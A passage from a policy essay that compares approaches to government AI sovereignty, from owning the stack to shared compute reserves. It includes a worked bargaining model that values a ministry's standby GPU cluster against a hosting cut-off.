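Two other differences from oil matter more for ownership. Oil can stay in the ground for decades and still be useful, but chips age. A state that nationalised a data centre would own machines that fell further behind every year, and it would have to buy replacements from the same suppliers. Weights, unlike oil, can be copied at almost no cost, so a government can secure a model without taking it away from anyone. Weights also fall behind as better models appear, but an old model can still do the job it did before. A government with limited bargaining power should therefore insist on a copy of the weights before it tries to own the machines.

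### Coordinating what others own

*Public AI*, a 2025 white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future, proposes that new public institutions coordinate companies, universities and open-source developers instead of attempting "complete vertical integration". The goal is to always have at least one fully open model that is nearly as capable as the best proprietary ones, supported by public computing and trained staff. (The paper shares its name with the service that hosts Apertus.)

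The paper ranks projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness" by how open they are, whom they serve and who controls them. Commercial projects with public benefits, such as Meta's open-source PyTorch software, are at the bottom. Public supercomputers are at level 3 and public datasets at level 4. Level 5 is a fully open model trained on commercial machines, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo, and level 6 is a model with public data and computing, such as Spain's Alia.

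This scale may help a government decide what to fund, but it measures control poorly because it ranks different kinds of things, such as datasets and supercomputers, against each other. Apertus is at level 6 for training but at level 5 when it runs on Amazon's machines. Even level 6 doesn't require domestic chips, and the Barcelona supercomputer used to train Alia has Nvidia chips.

The proposal also assumes that a public institution can get organisations it doesn't own to cooperate. Apertus's donated clusters suggest it can, at least while the donors are willing. If all the American donors had to leave on the same day, the coordinator would need money or machines of its own.

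### What sovereignty costs

In *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Whyman objects that strict sovereignty rules raise costs, slow growth and tie countries to infrastructure that quickly loses value. He cites a European study that estimated losses of €29 billion to €610 billion a year within two years from draft EU rules that would have discriminated against foreign clouds.

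The upper figure is 21 times the lower one because the result depends on how much of the economy the rules would cover. These figures are a good argument against imposing sovereign clouds on every company, but they have little bearing on a single ministry that wants to keep its own model running. The objection is much stronger against owning the full AI stack, which Brookings (2026) considers "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. Supporters of a fully European technology stack have proposed an initial investment of €300 billion.

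Whyman would reserve sovereign clouds for government services where the threat justifies the cost, and otherwise rely on portability, the ability to move software and data easily to another host. His best example is Ukraine. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine dropped its rule that data had to stay in the country and moved abroad ten petabytes from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. Keeping the data on machines in Ukraine would not have protected it from missiles. Fierce Network's *Sovereign cloud and AI* draws a similar lesson from Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in two neighbouring countries.

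Whyman also writes that sovereign AI doesn't need a sovereign cloud, because a country can build and deploy its model on most modern infrastructure. That is right about building the model, but keeping it running is harder because another host may have no free chips.

He also cites a 2018 estimate by the insurer Lloyd's of London that losing a top cloud provider for three to six days would cost the United States $6.9–14.7 billion. Losses of that size are a reason to spend something on protection, but whether a particular precaution is worthwhile depends on how its cost compares with the losses from the outage it would prevent.

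### Dependence by contract

In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) accept that most countries will depend on foreign AI and advise them to choose carefully where they do so. A government can control each layer of an AI system directly, steer it through regulation and purchasing, or depend on a supplier. They recommend having enough domestic computing to run models, but not to train the most advanced ones. They also recommend that governments sign multi-year agreements with the leading AI companies to guarantee capacity, stable prices, audit rights and uninterrupted service, and suggest that neighbouring countries could negotiate these together.

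In the foreword, Blair writes that failing to use the best systems is one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. The light use of Apertus gives this claim some support.

The agreements are the weak point, since they wouldn't have prevented the June 2026 order. Song and colleagues also expect countries to gain leverage by becoming indispensable in part of the supply chain, such as energy or specialised data. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country might be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers find alternatives.

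The Japanese example is stronger than the general advice. Japan has both domestic supercomputers and its own open-weight models, so in an emergency it would have models and machines to run them on.

### A shared reserve

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper for the Portulans Institute in Washington, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) also want a fallback, but one that several countries share. They argue that only the United States and China could come close to building the whole stack, and that every other country depends on one or both. They rate the EU as a leader on five of seven ways of governing AI, but as weak on nine of eleven layers of production. A supplier can withdraw from the EU no matter how good the EU's rules are.

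They propose backing the rules with a small pool of shared computing, which they compare to a spare wheel. They claim this would provide only "reversibility, not immunity", meaning that members could keep critical services going while they negotiated or looked for another supplier. The coalition might combine Europe's rules with chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, on the model of Airbus.

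This is a sensible middle position, but the paper doesn't give a size or cost for the reserve. It also treats the June order as proof that Europe needed one. But a reserve protects only models that its members already have, so no pool of chips could have run Fable 5 while Anthropic held the weights.

Sharing a pool of chips saves money when members need it at different times, as with fire insurance, but an order against all foreigners would make every member need it at once. A member might also keep its chips for itself in a crisis. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that members could defect, but they leave a full analysis to others. As a partial answer, they recommend agreeing on the rules before building anything.

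### A worked example

A simple bargaining model illustrates what a reserve could be worth. All its numbers are invented except the rental price of the chips, so the result is not an estimate.

Suppose the host of the ministry of social affairs demands something new, such as a much higher price. The ministry accepts if the demand would cost it less than leaving:

D < M + d × T

D is the cost of the demand, M the cost of migrating to another host, d the loss for each day without service, and T the number of days without service. If migration costs $2 million, each lost day costs $200,000 and finding a new host takes 60 days, leaving costs

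2 + 0.2 × 60 = $14 million

The ministry would therefore give in to any demand that cost it less than $14 million.

Now suppose it has a standby cluster that takes t days to start and then carries a share s of the normal service. The cost of leaving becomes

M + d × [t + (1 − s) × (T − t)]

With a start-up time of two days and a share of 80%, that is

2 + 0.2 × [2 + 0.2 × 58] ≈ $4.7 million

The ministry can now refuse any demand above $4.7 million. If the host knows this, it will probably ask for less, so the cluster can save money even if nobody ever switches it on. If the host cuts the ministry off without making a demand, as it might under sanctions, the cluster reduces the loss by the same $9.3 million.

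If 16 Nvidia B200s are enough, they would cost about $950,000 a year at the South Korean ministry's valuation of about $6.80 per chip-hour. The cluster would then pay for itself if it prevented one such loss about every ten years.

It is worth much less if the ministry neglects it or has to share it:

| Standby cluster | Days to start | Share of service carried | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
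| None | – | 0% | $14.0 million |
| New and tested | 2 | 80% | $4.7 million |
| Never tested | 30 | 80% | $9.2 million |
| Use of the service has quadrupled since purchase | 2 | 20% | $11.7 million |
| Eight similar ministries need it at once | 2 | 10% each | $12.8 million |
| Too little memory for the current model | – | 0% | $14.0 million |

In the fourth row, the chips work as well as before, but the service now needs more than they can provide. Buying cheaply makes this worse. India's GPU scheme favoured the lowest bidders, and Sitaraman and Parek report concerns that this would reward suppliers of chips near the end of their useful life. The last row is a hard limit. A reserve of eight H100s, for example, couldn't run an uncompressed model with 400 billion weights at all. The ministry could keep a smaller model ready for that case. If a few kinds of request account for most of the daily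 loss, it could also get more from a small cluster by reserving it for urgent work.

A contract that required the host to keep the service running for 60 days while the ministry moved might do even better, because T would be zero and leaving would cost only $2 million. This is the best argument for the Tony Blair Institute's approach, but the clause fails if the order comes from the host's government rather than the host itself, and the ministry then needs the cluster.

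The model leaves out a good deal. A host that wins once can come back with another demand, so the formula understates the value of leaving. The host also loses something when a customer leaves, though one ministry may not matter much to a hyperscaler. The daily loss may also change as an outage goes on. The Lloyd's figures are nearly constant, at about $2.3 billion a day for a three-day outage and $2.5 billion a day for a six-day one, but they are estimates for a whole economy over less than a week. A benefits office might cope easily for two days but be in serious trouble after twenty.

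### What evidence could settle

Each of the five positions makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Own several layers | Public clouds fail as often as private ones, or agencies keep buying private models anyway |
| Coordinate what others own | Several partners leave together and the coordinator can't replace them |
| Avoid costly sovereignty rules | Cut-offs cost more than the rules would have, or governments that planned to move find no free chips |
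| Depend by contract | Most interruptions come from government orders, which no contract can stop |
| Share a reserve | Members withhold their chips in a crisis, or suppliers treat countries with a reserve no better than others |

Theory alone can't settle the choice between them, because it depends on how long a move takes, and governments seldom publish that figure. If the ministry in the example could move in five days instead of 60, leaving would cost $3 million without the 16-chip cluster and $2.5 million with it. The cluster wouldn't be worth its cost unless the ministry expected about two cut-offs a year. If the move took a whole year, the cluster would save $58 million.

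A ministry could get a first estimate by moving its service to a second host for a week and recording the staff hours, the days lost and what broke. This estimate would probably be too low, because in a real cut-off many other customers would be looking for chips at the same time.
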